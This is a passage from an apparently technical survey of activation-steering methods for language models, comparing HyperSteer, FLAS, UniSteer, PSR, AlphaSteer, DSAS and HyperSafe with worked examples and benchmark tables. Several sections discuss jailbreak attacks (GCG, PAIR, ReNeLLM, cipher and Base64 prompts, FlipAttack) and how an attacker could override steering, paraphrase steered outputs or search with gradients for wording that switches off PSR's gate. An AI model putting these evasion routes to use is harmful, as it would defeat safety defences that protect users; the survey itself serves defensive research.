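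Even if the steering survives an override, competitors can still copy the model by rewriting its answers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay asked a second model, Qwen2.5 14B, to rewrite the steered answers plainly and keep every fact. The rewritten answers were easy to learn from again. A simpler paraphrasing program had not restored this, so the attacker needs a capable model, but anyone can download Qwen2.5 14B.

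Users can get around most of Wu and colleagues' rules in the same way, by converting the answer afterwards into capital letters or Spanish, for example. But converting an answer cannot restore information that a steered model has left out, so suppressing harmful content is a different problem from controlling style.

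## June 2025 to 2026: networks that compute the edit for each instruction and input

A vector trained with RePS covers one concept, so each new concept requires more examples and another round of training. HyperSteer, which Sun and colleagues published in June 2025, is a single network that turns any written instruction into a steering vector. It matched prompting on concepts from its training data but scored lower on new ones. Two methods from 2026, FLAS and PSR, scored higher than prompting on AxBench, although FLAS's lead on new concepts is too small to be reliable on the larger of the two Gemma models.

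### A network that writes the vector

The AxBench team's earlier model for predicting steering vectors was trained on thousands of finished vectors. HyperSteer doesn't need finished vectors because its training evaluates the steered model's output. Its best version also takes the user's prompt into account.

The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the model to be steered, with the last layers removed. It keeps 22 of 26 layers for Gemma 2 2B and 34 of 42 for Gemma 2 9B. Each remaining layer gains a cross-attention unit, which brings in information from another network. In the smaller hypernetwork, these units offset the parameters lost with the removed layers, so its total is almost exactly the same as Gemma 2 2B's.

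Suppose the operator's instruction is to answer in C++ syntax, and the user asks how to sort a list of numbers. HyperSteer then works as follows:

1. The base model, which stays frozen, processes the user's question. This gives one activation per token at layer 20, the layer to be steered.
2. The hypernetwork processes the operator's instruction. In every layer, cross-attention also draws on the activations from step 1.
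3. A small network converts the hypernetwork's final activation for the last token of the instruction into a vector.
4. The base model answers the question with this vector added to every token's activation at layer 20.

The edit is therefore

new h = h + H(s, x)

where s is the operator's instruction, x is the user's prompt and H is the hypernetwork. All tokens get the same vector, but a different prompt gives a different vector.

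The hypernetwork is trained on AxBench responses that contain the concept, with 72 responses for each of about 16,000 concepts. The loss is the language-modelling loss on the steered model's output. Its gradient passes back through the frozen base model and updates only the hypernetwork's weights.

### Three versions and their scores

Sun and colleagues compared three versions that differ in how much they use the user's prompt. The no-context version receives only the instruction. The second version appends the user's prompt to the instruction and processes the two as one text. The third is the cross-attention version described above.

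The table gives AxBench steering scores at layer 20. Held-in concepts appeared in the training data, though with different user prompts, and held-out concepts did not appear.

| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer, no context | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
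| HyperSteer, prompt appended | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

Giving the network the user's prompt helped on both models. On held-out concepts for the 9B model, appending the prompt added 0.127 to the score of the no-context version, and cross-attention added another 0.174. Part of the first gain may come simply from letting the network set the vector's length. The no-context version always outputs a vector of length one, which a separate step scales for each concept. The other two versions set the length themselves, so they can steer harder on some prompts than on others.

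The prompt seems to adjust the vector without changing it completely. When the cross-attention version produced 2,500 vectors for ten concepts across 250 prompts, those for the same concept pointed in similar directions. Its cross-attention units also concentrated on the same few tokens of the user's prompt, whichever word of the instruction they were processing.

### Two losses, and what the network needs

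For the no-context version, Sun and colleagues also tried a reconstruction loss, which trains the hypernetwork to reproduce existing ReFT-r1 vectors:

loss = (1 − cosine similarity) + squared distance

Suppose the target is (1, 0) and the hypernetwork outputs (0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity is 0.6 and the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8, so the loss is (1 − 0.6) + 0.8 = 1.2. Because both vectors have length one, the squared distance is twice the first term, so it adds no information and the loss depends only on direction.

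In a small test on Gemma 2 2B, with ten concepts and one pass through the training data, reconstruction scored 0.511 on held-in concepts and 0.375 on held-out ones. The language-modelling loss scored 0.517 and 0.340. Sun and colleagues judged the two comparable and chose language modelling. Language modelling also suits the better versions, whose vectors should vary with the prompt, because reconstruction targets a ReFT-r1 vector, which is the same for every prompt.

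They used the same small test to find out which parts of the cross-attention version matter:

| Change | Held-in | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 layers, starting from Gemma's weights | 0.733 | 0.623 |
| 20 layers, starting from random weights | 0.601 | 0.582 |
| 8 layers | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| 4 layers | 0.713 | 0.597 |
| 2 layers | 0.707 | 0.549 |

Initialising the hypernetwork with Gemma's weights helped, mainly on held-in concepts. Adding layers helped more on held-out concepts, where the score rose by 0.074 between 2 and 20 layers. With only ten concepts, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are weak evidence. Still, a two-layer hypernetwork reached 88% of the twenty-layer one's held-out score, so copying most of the base model may be wasteful.

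Later designs are much smaller. *VISTA* (2026) uses a hypernetwork with 2.4 million parameters to generate one vector per user for Llama 3 8B, based on values inferred from a few of the user's survey answers. *HyperTransport* (2026) applies the idea to image generators, using a network 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the generator. Both are designed for a narrower task than HyperSteer, which has to handle thousands of text concepts.

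The number of training concepts mattered most. Sun and colleagues trained on sets of 10 to about 16,000 concepts and found that held-out scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number, so each doubling added about the same amount. With the full set, HyperSteer's held-out scores were 0.608 and 0.934, close to the 0.606 and 0.892 for RePS vectors trained separately on each concept.

### Is HyperSteer on a par with prompting?

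Sun and colleagues call HyperSteer "on par" with prompting in their abstract but "slightly behind" in their results. "On par" fits only the held-in concepts, where HyperSteer scored 0.011 higher than prompting on the 2B model and 0.016 higher on the 9B model. On held-out concepts it scored 0.154 and 0.157 lower, or 80% and 86% of prompting's scores.

Prompting, which involves no training on either set, scored slightly higher on the held-out concepts than on the held-in ones, so the held-out concepts were not inherently harder. HyperSteer's score therefore dropped because those concepts were outside its training data. Hypernetworks are built mainly to handle new instructions without new training, so the held-out comparison is the relevant one, and prompting scores clearly higher on it. Parity on the held-in concepts would matter to an operator who can fix the list of concepts in advance and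 train on all of them.

The judge may also have favoured HyperSteer, which was trained on GPT-4o mini's responses. The scores fell when Sun and colleagues trained it on responses written by Gemma 2 2B instead. They suggest that Gemma's responses may be worse, or that the judge may give higher scores to text in its own style. If the second explanation is right, some of HyperSteer's score comes from imitating that style, which the prompted Gemma was not trained to do.

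### Moving the activation in several steps

HyperSteer adds the same vector to every token in a single step. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced flow-based activation steering (FLAS), which instead moves each token's activation in several small steps and recalculates that token's direction before each one.

A network v supplies the direction, which they call a velocity. It takes the current activation h, the time t already travelled and the description c of the concept. With N steps and a total time T, each step is

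hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) × v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

Suppose T is 2, N is 2 and the activation starts at (1, 4). If the first velocity is (2, 0), the activation moves to (3, 4). The network then computes a new velocity there, say (1, −2), and the activation ends at (4, 2). A single step of length 2 along the first velocity would have ended at (5, 4). If v always returned the same vector, FLAS would reduce to ordinary steering with a factor of T.

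The network is about the size of one transformer layer. A frozen copy of the base model's first two layers encodes the concept's description. The network receives this encoding through cross-attention and information from earlier tokens through self-attention. The version for Gemma 2 2B has 97.6 million trained parameters, about one twenty-seventh as many as HyperSteer.

FLAS trains on AxBench's responses with the concept and needs no contrasting ones. At each training step it draws T at random between 0.5 and 2, much as RePS draws its steering factor, and takes three steps. The loss is

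loss = language-modelling loss + 0.1 × average cosine similarity between the velocities for different concepts

The second term discourages the network from learning one edit for everything. Jin and colleagues found that without it, the held-out score on the 2B model fell from 1.015 to 0.932, and the text broke down at high values of T.

| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
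|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

Based on these results, Jin and colleagues call FLAS the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. Its lead of 0.253 on held-out concepts for the 2B model is large, and FLAS achieved it with T fixed at 2 rather than by searching for the best strength for each concept, as AxBench does. FLAS also did almost as well on held-out concepts as on held-in ones.

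FLAS's lead of 0.022 on held-out concepts with the 9B model is much weaker evidence. Its score comes from 100 concepts, and Jin and colleagues estimated on the 2B model that the score from such a sample can easily differ by up to 0.038 from the average over all 500. They also took the scores for prompting and HyperSteer from earlier papers. The AxBench team had not released its list of held-out concepts, so FLAS was tested on a different set. Its outputs could also be up to 256 tokens long, twice AxBench's limit.

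Jin and colleagues also trained FLAS for Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, where it scored 0.960 on held-out concepts. The method therefore works on another model family, but they compare this score only with prompting on Gemma 2 2B, so the result does not show that FLAS beats prompting on Qwen.

Taking several steps accounts for less than half of FLAS's improvement over HyperSteer. On held-out concepts with the 2B model, FLAS scored 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three, and further steps made no reliable difference. The one-step version already beat HyperSteer by 0.229, probably in part because each token gets its own edit. The edits for different tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, whereas a shared vector would give 1.

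Training on more concepts again helped. On the 2B model, FLAS began to outscore prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts and was still improving at 16,000.

The sample outputs show that an answer can get a high score despite containing invented material. When Gemma 2 2B was steered towards numerical references and asked about Nietzsche's influence, its answer described a made-up "High-Impact-Recall-Source (HIRS) framework" with ratings such as "A10B5". The judge gave this answer 1.2 and the prompted answer, an ordinary summary without numbers, 0. AxBench does not rate accuracy, so the invention did not lower the score. In all six examples that Jin and colleagues print, the steered answer received only 1 out of 2 for fluency.

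### Learning which activations go with a description

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also moves activations along a learned flow. It learns what activations look like when a text fits a given description, such as "Be helpful", and then moves an activation towards that pattern, whereas FLAS learns whichever edit makes the desired text likely.

It uses flow matching, a technique from image generation in which a network learns to turn random noise into realistic data. Each training step goes as follows:

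1. Take an activation a₁ from a text that fits the description c, and a list of random numbers a₀ of the same length.
2. Pick a time t between 0 and 1, and compute the point aₜ = (1 − t) × a₀ + t × a₁ on the straight line between them.
3. Have the network predict the velocity from aₜ, t, c, the layer and the token's position.
4. Compute the loss, |predicted velocity − (a₁ − a₀)|², and adjust the network to lower it.

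If a₁ is (4, 2), a₀ is (0, −2) and t is 0.5, the point is (2, 0) and the correct velocity is (4, 4). A prediction of (3, 4) gives a loss of 1. The same point could lie on paths to many different activations, so the network learns an average velocity for each point, time and description.

To steer, UniSteer runs this flow backwards from the model's current activation, using a description of the current behaviour, until the activation is part of the way back to noise. It then runs the flow forwards using a description of the desired behaviour and puts the result back into the model. Going further back gives a stronger edit. Shi and colleagues went halfway back to steer personality traits. At that point, some of the original activation remains and the rest follows the new description.

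The loss depends only on activations, not on the text the edited model writes. Difference of means has the same limitation. The advantage is that one network can learn from many kinds of labelled text. Shi and colleagues used about 270,000 examples covering personality traits, AxBench concepts, helpful and harmless answers, and lists of formatting rules. They trained a separate flow for each of three models and edited one middle layer.

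| Test and method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits, difference of means | 67.3 | 28.0 | 80.7 |
| Traits, LoReFT | 20.8 | 54.7 | 42.8 |
| Traits, UniSteer | 72.0 | 77.7 | 81.8 |
| AxBench, difference of means | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| AxBench, LoReFT | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| AxBench, UniSteer | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The trait scores are averages out of 100 for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and the AxBench scores use the usual scale of 0 to 2. UniSteer led in five of the six comparisons with a single network, whereas the other methods needed separate training for each trait or concept. On the 7B model, it also raised the share of truthful and informative answers in TruthfulQA from 85.9% to 90.8%.

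The tests have several weaknesses. The AxBench test covers only ten concepts, and the training data include AxBench examples, so the test does not show how well UniSteer handles new concepts. The trait scores leave out every response rated 40 or lower for coherence, which hides outputs that the steering ruined. For each model and test, Shi and colleagues also tuned a guidance scale, which amplifies the effect of the description. Most importantly, they report no prompting score for traits or concepts, so the results do not show whether UniSteer works better than a written instruction.

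In one test, the prompt included up to ten written rules, and the score was the share of responses that met every rule a program could check. UniSteer raised this share from 10.4% to 13.1% on the 7B model. With up to five rules, the share stayed at 21.5%. Steering therefore added little to a prompt that already stated the rules.

The flow can also classify text by partly reversing an activation, rebuilding it under each candidate description, and picking the description with the smallest error. On ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about social groups, its accuracy ranged from 80% to 85%, compared with 77% to 80% for LoReFT.

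### Copying the effect of a prompt

Since prompting was the method to beat, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does to the activations and trained an edit to do the same. They call the result a prompt steering replacement, or PSR. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give the model a question together with a steering instruction, and have it write a response.
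2. Discard the response if a judge finds that it lacks the desired trait or is incoherent.
3. Process the remaining responses twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without it.
4. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, token by token.

Each difference is the edit that the instruction made at that token. The edits were very small at some tokens and large at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from the trait. A fixed vector with a constant factor cannot reproduce this pattern.

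PSR therefore adds a gate to the vector:

new h = h + α × max(0, h · w + b) × z

Here z is the direction to add, α is the overall strength, and w and b set the gate. Take z = (3, −1), w = (0.5, 0), b = −1 and α = 1. For the activation (6, 4), the gate is 3 − 1 = 2, so the edit adds (6, −2). For (1, 4), it is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which becomes 0, so the activation does not change. PSR still uses its gate after training, whereas ReFT-r1 computes its strength from the activations only during training.

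Heyman and Vandeputte tried two objectives. The first minimises the squared difference between the activations produced by PSR and by the instruction, at the steered layer and all later ones. The second is the language-modelling loss on the response. They also compared an edit at one layer with jointly trained edits at every layer. Because step 2 removes the instruction's failures, the trained edit can in principle work more often than the prompt it copies.

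For personality traits, they adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then had a judge rate how strongly the answers showed the trait. The table shows scores for edits trained on the first objective, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
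| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The gate clearly helped when steering a single layer. Steering every layer helped more, and the gate then made little difference on average. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that when the edit is constant, later layers redistribute its effect to the appropriate tokens. Difference of means at one layer scored only 29 to 35, so most of the improvement came from training against the prompt's activations and from editing more layers.

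For sycophancy on the 3B model, PSR at every layer copied the prompt's effect very closely. From layer 10 onwards, it matched the activations under the original instruction more closely than a differently worded instruction for the same trait did.

On AxBench, the every-layer PSR scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 on the 9B model, ahead of prompting at 0.731 and 1.075. Fixed vectors at every layer scored 0.783 and 1.053, so the gate mattered more here. These are held-in results, because PSR needs separate training for each concept. They can be compared with HyperSteer's held-in scores of 0.742 and 1.091, but not with the held-out scores of HyperSteer or FLAS.

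PSR scored higher than prompting only because it added more of the concept. On the 2B model, its concept rating was 1.064, compared with 0.719 for prompting, but its rating for following the user's instruction was lower, at 1.427 compared with 1.760. On the 9B model, the gap in instruction following was smaller, with PSR at 1.743 and prompting at 1.858. An operator who cares more about useful answers than about the concept might still prefer prompting.

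PSR did worse on formatting rules. On Gemma 2 9B, the prompt produced the required format 85.7% of the time and the best PSR version 71.9%. Part of the gap arises because 5 of the 12 kinds of rule include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single direction cannot specify. Without those five, the figures were 85.4% and 78.7%. Combining a one-layer PSR with the prompt did better than either alone, at 93.1% over all 12 kinds. On the conference page for *Steer Like the LLM*, the researchers write that PSR handles single instructions and cannot yet replace a full system prompt.

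### When the user's text shapes the edit

Sun and colleagues begin with jailbreaks as a weakness of prompting, and Heyman and Vandeputte likewise mention prompt injection, in which planted text overrides the operator's instructions. Neither team tested an attack, even in an appendix, and neither did Jin and colleagues or Shi and colleagues. The FLAS and PSR papers compare against HyperSteer only by copying its published scores, so they do not test its robustness.

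In most of these newer designs, the user's text influences the edit. Testing against attacks therefore matters more for these methods than for a fixed vector, which users cannot change.

The HyperSteer version with the appended prompt is the most exposed to attack through the user's message. Its hypernetwork processes the operator's instruction and the user's message as one text and starts as a copy of an instruction-tuned model, so the override messages that work on system prompts might also work on it. The cross-attention version is less directly exposed because its hypernetwork receives activations instead of words, but those activations still depend on what the user wrote. Only the no-context version keeps the user's text away from the hypernetwork, and it had the lowest scores.

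PSR's gate gives attackers another way to defeat the steering. In the example above, the edit adds (6, −2) to the activation (6, 4) and nothing to (1, 4). An attacker who finds wording that moves the important activations from (6, 4) to (1, 4) can switch the steering off instead of having to cancel it. A white-box attacker could search for such wording with gradients, since the gate is a simple function of the activation. FLAS and UniSteer also compute their edits from the current activation, but no single gate turns those edits on or off.

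This dependence on the user's prompt could also make a defence stronger. A fixed vector has the same strength whether or not the user tries to override it, while a network that takes in the prompt could learn to steer more strongly when the prompt contains an override. The training data would need to include such prompts. AxBench's training data does not include them, and PSR's training discards the cases in which the model failed to follow the steering instruction. The override messages that Wu and colleagues used against RePS vectors would be an easy first test for all four methods.

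## June 2025 to 2026: learning to refuse only harmful requests

HyperSteer, FLAS and PSR adapt the edit to each input so that the model expresses a concept better. A defence has a more pressing reason to adapt, because it should make the model refuse harmful requests and answer all others. Adding the same refusal vector to every prompt does not achieve both. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added such a vector to every prompt given to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model then refused 100% of jailbreak attempts, up from 48%, but it answered only 4% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, down from 92.4%.

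Their own method learns how strongly to apply the vector to each prompt. It made each of three models refuse more than 90% of attacks on average and left ordinary answers almost unchanged. Later comparisons were less favourable, and one study found that steering did no better than a classifier that triggers a fixed refusal message.

### Conditions set by hand

Earlier methods used conditions that researchers set largely by hand. Conditional activation steering (CAST) compares the prompt's activation with a stored condition vector and adds the refusal vector only if their cosine similarity is on the harmful side of a threshold. *AdaSteer* always adds two vectors, one towards refusal and one towards compliance. The strength of each is a linear function of the activation's position along a matching direction. *AdaSteer* fits the two functions to the strengths that sample prompts needed, then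 adjusts them by grid search.

Published results for CAST suggest that a threshold can miss harmful requests or catch harmless ones. Both papers tested it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B against ReNeLLM, an attack that disguises a harmful request as a task such as completing code. With CAST, the model refused 1% of these attacks in *AdaSteer* and 100% in the tests by Sheng and colleagues. But in the latter tests, CAST also reduced accuracy on two sets of maths problems to zero on all three models. Sheng and colleagues found that, for Llama, most maths problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold.

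### How AlphaSteer computes its edit

AlphaSteer replaces the threshold with a fitted matrix Δ, which has as many rows and columns as the activation has entries:

new h = h + steering factor × Δh

The matrix has to make Δh close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones.

To meet the first requirement, AlphaSteer uses the null space of the benign activations, the set of directions along which none of them has any component. Suppose activations have three entries and the benign examples are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The third entry is always 0, so the null space is the third axis. A projection matrix P keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and removes the rest. It turns both benign activations into (0, 0, 0) and a harmful activation (2, 2, 4) into (0, 0, 4). AlphaSteer applies P and then a trained matrix M, so Δ = MP, and the edit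 is zero for the benign examples whatever M contains.

For the second requirement, AlphaSteer fits M by regularised least squares, which minimises

loss = sum over harmful activations of |MPh − r|² + α × |MP|²

The last term is α times the sum of the squared entries of MP. It keeps those entries small to limit overfitting. Suppose the harmful activations are (2, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 2), r is (−5, 0, 5), and α is 10, the value that Sheng and colleagues generally use. After the projection only the third entries, 4 and 2, remain, so only the third column of M matters. If that column is m, the loss is

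|4m − r|² + |2m − r|² + 10 × |m|²

It is lowest at m = (4 + 2) ÷ (16 + 4 + 10) × r = 0.2r, or (−1, 0, 1). The edit for (2, 2, 4) is 4 × (−1, 0, 1) = (−4, 0, 4). With a steering factor of 0.5, the activation becomes (0, 2, 6), and the benign activations do not change. A formula gives the best M directly, so the method doesn't need gradient descent.

Every edit in this example is a multiple of r, and the same holds for the full method. Because the target is the same vector for every harmful prompt, the solution always has the form

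Δh = (w · h) × r

where w is a single fitted vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but it amounts to one refusal vector and one linear score that sets its strength. AlphaSteer is thus a close relative of PSR's gate, without the cut-off at zero. A prompt with a negative score moves away from refusal.

Sheng and colleagues collected about 14,000 benign prompts. With that many activations of 4,096 numbers each, there would normally be some component along every direction. They therefore treat the 60% of directions that the benign activations use least as if they were unused, so harmless prompts get a small edit instead of none.

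### AlphaSteer against seven attacks

Sheng and colleagues applied seven attacks to 100 harmful questions. The attacks included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, ReNeLLM, a role-play prompt, and requests written in ciphers or encodings such as Base64. The researchers fitted M on 2,000 harmful prompts, half of them from a collection of jailbreaks, but excluded these seven attack types. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had refused.

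The table compares each model without steering, with the refusal vector added to every prompt, and with AlphaSteer. The third column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model answered, and the last two give accuracy on maths problems.

| Model and defence | Attacks refused | Harmless questions answered | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 48.0% | 92.4% | 45% | 81% |
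| Llama 3.1 8B, every prompt | 100.0% | 4.0% | 37% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 46% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 20.6% | 97.2% | 67% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, every prompt | 100.0% | 71.6% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 65% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 24.7% | 82.0% | 44% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B, every prompt | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 43% | 79% |

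AlphaSteer's protection was a few points lower, but it kept nearly all of the model's usefulness. On general instructions, a judge preferred its answers to the unsteered model's about 48% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With the unconditional vector, utility fell as refusals rose, and a lower steering factor did not avoid this trade-off. AlphaSteer also did better than fine-tuning Llama to refuse, using the same amount of data. The fine-tuned model stopped 68.6% of attacks, and its preference rate fell to 31.4%. AlphaSteer's weakest result was on Llama, where 37% of the cipher attacks still succeeded.

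The perfect scores for the unconditional vector probably overstate how well it works. Llama steered with this vector answered one harmful Base64 request with encoded gibberish, while AlphaSteer produced a plain refusal. The judge's only labels were "reject" and "jailbreak", so it may have counted such gibberish as a refusal.

A small change in the steering factor can also greatly change how well AlphaSteer protects a model. Against one variant of FlipAttack, which hides a request by flipping its characters or words, the share of attacks refused was 2% at a factor of 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5, the default for Llama. A factor of 0.4 still stopped every attack generated by AdvPrompter.

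### What the null space needs

The number of directions that count as unused sets the balance between safety and utility. When Sheng and colleagues treated 10% of Llama's directions as unused, the model refused 81.8% of attacks. At 99%, it refused 98.8%, but its accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 84% to 33% because the edit no longer had to preserve most of what the benign prompts had in common.

The method also needs plenty of benign data. With 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that Llama answered fell from 91.2% to 58%. Protection against attacks did not weaken, so an operator who tested only attacks would miss the problem. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that steered models stayed more useful when more benign activations defined the null space. However,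 the benign examples need not cover every subject. Leaving out all maths lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by four points and did not lower Llama's.

Sheng and colleagues tried replacing the linear fit with a more flexible function, a two-layer neural network, but it did not help. With the network, Llama refused 93.4% of attacks but answered only 63.6% of the harmless questions. They suspect that the network overfitted.

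Attackers can target AlphaSteer's score, as they can PSR's gate. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that one kind of attack gets past AlphaSteer half the time.

Training may not be necessary for results this good. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses neither training nor a refusal vector. It compares how widely the model spreads its attention while answering with how widely it did so while processing the prompt. If attention stays more spread out during the answer, TERM shrinks or reverses what one layer adds to the residual stream. On the same three models, and with six of the same seven attacks, TERM stopped 97.0%, 98.4% and 89.3% of attacks on average. It refused between 1.2% and 5.2% of the harmless but alarming questions, fewer than the unsteered models did. The two papers ran separate tests, so small differences between TERM and AlphaSteer mean little,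 but AlphaSteer has a clear advantage only on Gemma.

### DSAS: a strength for each token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separate the decision of when to steer from the edit itself. Their method, DSAS, can be added to any existing steering method. For each token and layer, it computes a gate g between 0 and 1:

g = σ(θ · h + b)

new h = (1 − g) × h + g × (steered h)

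Suppose steering would change the activation (1, 4) to (7, 2). If the gate g is 0.25, the result is 0.75 × (1, 4) + 0.25 × (7, 2) = (2.5, 3.5). A gate near 0 leaves a token's activation almost unchanged.

In the basic version, θ and b come from a classifier trained to separate 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones. Nobody had labelled which tokens made a sentence toxic, so the classifier learns from each sentence's average activation, although DSAS later applies it to single tokens. As with a probe, this training ignores the model's output.

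A second version trains the gate and the edit together by gradient descent. Its loss has two parts:

loss = distance between steered toxic and ordinary activations + average squared change to neutral activations

The distance compares the two groups as wholes because the toxic and ordinary sentences are not paired. Without the second part, nothing penalised needless steering, so training pushed the gate close to 1 for every token.

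One demonstration steered a model away from bananas. Given the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the model steered with ungated difference of means continued with text about programming. With the gate, it continued the story, even at twice the steering factor.

In the main test, the models continued prompts designed to draw out toxic text. The table shows the percentage of toxic output at the steering strength that reduced it most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU by more than 3%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

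| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Difference of means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Best jointly trained DSAS | 5.2 | 0.9 | 12.9 |

DSAS improved difference of means on all three models, while AlphaSteer did worse than ungated difference of means on two of them. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found AlphaSteer's trade-off especially poor on Qwen2.5 7B, where CAST also beat it by more than five points. The jointly trained version uses a different edit from difference of means. With that edit but a separately trained gate, toxic output was 4.0% on Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2.3% on Gemma and 12.8% on Qwen2.5 7B, so joint training helped only on Gemma.

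They argue that AlphaSteer's large matrix makes it prone to overfitting when data are scarce. The matrix is less flexible than its size suggests, since the fit reduces to a single score and a single vector. Scarce data are still a plausible explanation, because the study is about steering with a few dozen sentences, and AlphaSteer had already lost much of its selectivity on Llama with 3,000 benign prompts.

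The comparison therefore favours DSAS only for reducing toxicity when operators have little data. It does not test whether DSAS makes a model refuse a disguised request for dangerous instructions. A jailbreak can consist of harmless-looking tokens, which would be harder for a gate that evaluates tokens one at a time.

### HyperSafe: a hypernetwork that writes a classifier

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary tasks can weaken its refusals, and an operator with many fine-tuned models would have to repair each one. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, trained a hypernetwork for this purpose. Its name and its use of activations suggest a relative of HyperSteer, but it edits neither the activations nor the weights of the model it protects. It generates the weights of a separate safety classifier, as follows:

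1. Run the fine-tuned model on 50 prompts from its own task, and average the final token's activation at each layer.
2. Give these averages to the hypernetwork, which outputs the weights of a small side network, with 3% to 4% as many parameters as the model.
3. For each new prompt, have the side network score how harmful the request is from the model's activations.
4. If the score is above a threshold, return a refusal. Otherwise, let the fine-tuned model answer as usual.

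Aliev and colleagues first fine-tuned models on 18 datasets and trained a side network for each. They then trained the hypernetwork to reproduce the side networks' weights and to classify prompts correctly. They tested it on versions of both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B fine-tuned on datasets it had not seen, using 12 such datasets in total over three rounds.

Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful responses to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and benchmark. HyperSafe reduced it to 0.7% or less in every case. Average accuracy on the fine-tuned tasks fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen, although Llama's accuracy fell by about 3.5 points on each of two tasks. A side network generated for a LoRA-tuned model also worked on a model fully fine-tuned for the same task.

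These rates are lower than the original models' rates, which were between 0.2% and 4.7% on the same prompts. HyperSafe therefore makes the models stricter than they were before fine-tuning, but the results don't show whether they also refuse more harmless requests. Accuracy on tasks such as commonsense questions is a weak test of this, because few of those prompts sound dangerous. The three safety benchmarks contain plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks.

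### Where to measure the refusal direction

If a good classifier can trigger a refusal by itself, steering has to offer something more. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested whether it does in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. They also found that a refusal vector's effect depends on where in the layer the researcher measures it.

Bosco and Srinivasan computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts twice, once from a layer's output before it is added to the residual stream and once from the stream after the addition. They used transformers and models with other architectures, including Falcon-Mamba 7B, which carries information between tokens in a running state instead of using attention.

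A separately trained detector turned steering on or off once per prompt. The attack was meant to make the model begin its answer with a phrase of agreement, and it succeeded 98% of the time on both undefended models below. All three settings changed the activations by the same amount.

| Vector measured in | Vector added to | Falcon-Mamba 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6% | 15% |
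| Fresh output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

Whether steering worked depended on where the vector was measured. Changing where it was added made little difference, since the gap between 15% and 23% is within the margin of error for 100 prompts.

The failures in the last row may be incoherent text rather than useful harmful answers. In a related test, CAST also took its direction from Falcon-Mamba's residual stream and had an attack success rate of 100%, but only about a tenth of the answers were coherent. The rest were repetitive text that the judge counted as compliance. GPT-4o may not have counted such text as compliance when it judged the AlphaSteer tests, so attack success rates for strong steering partly depend on how the judge treats incoherent answers.

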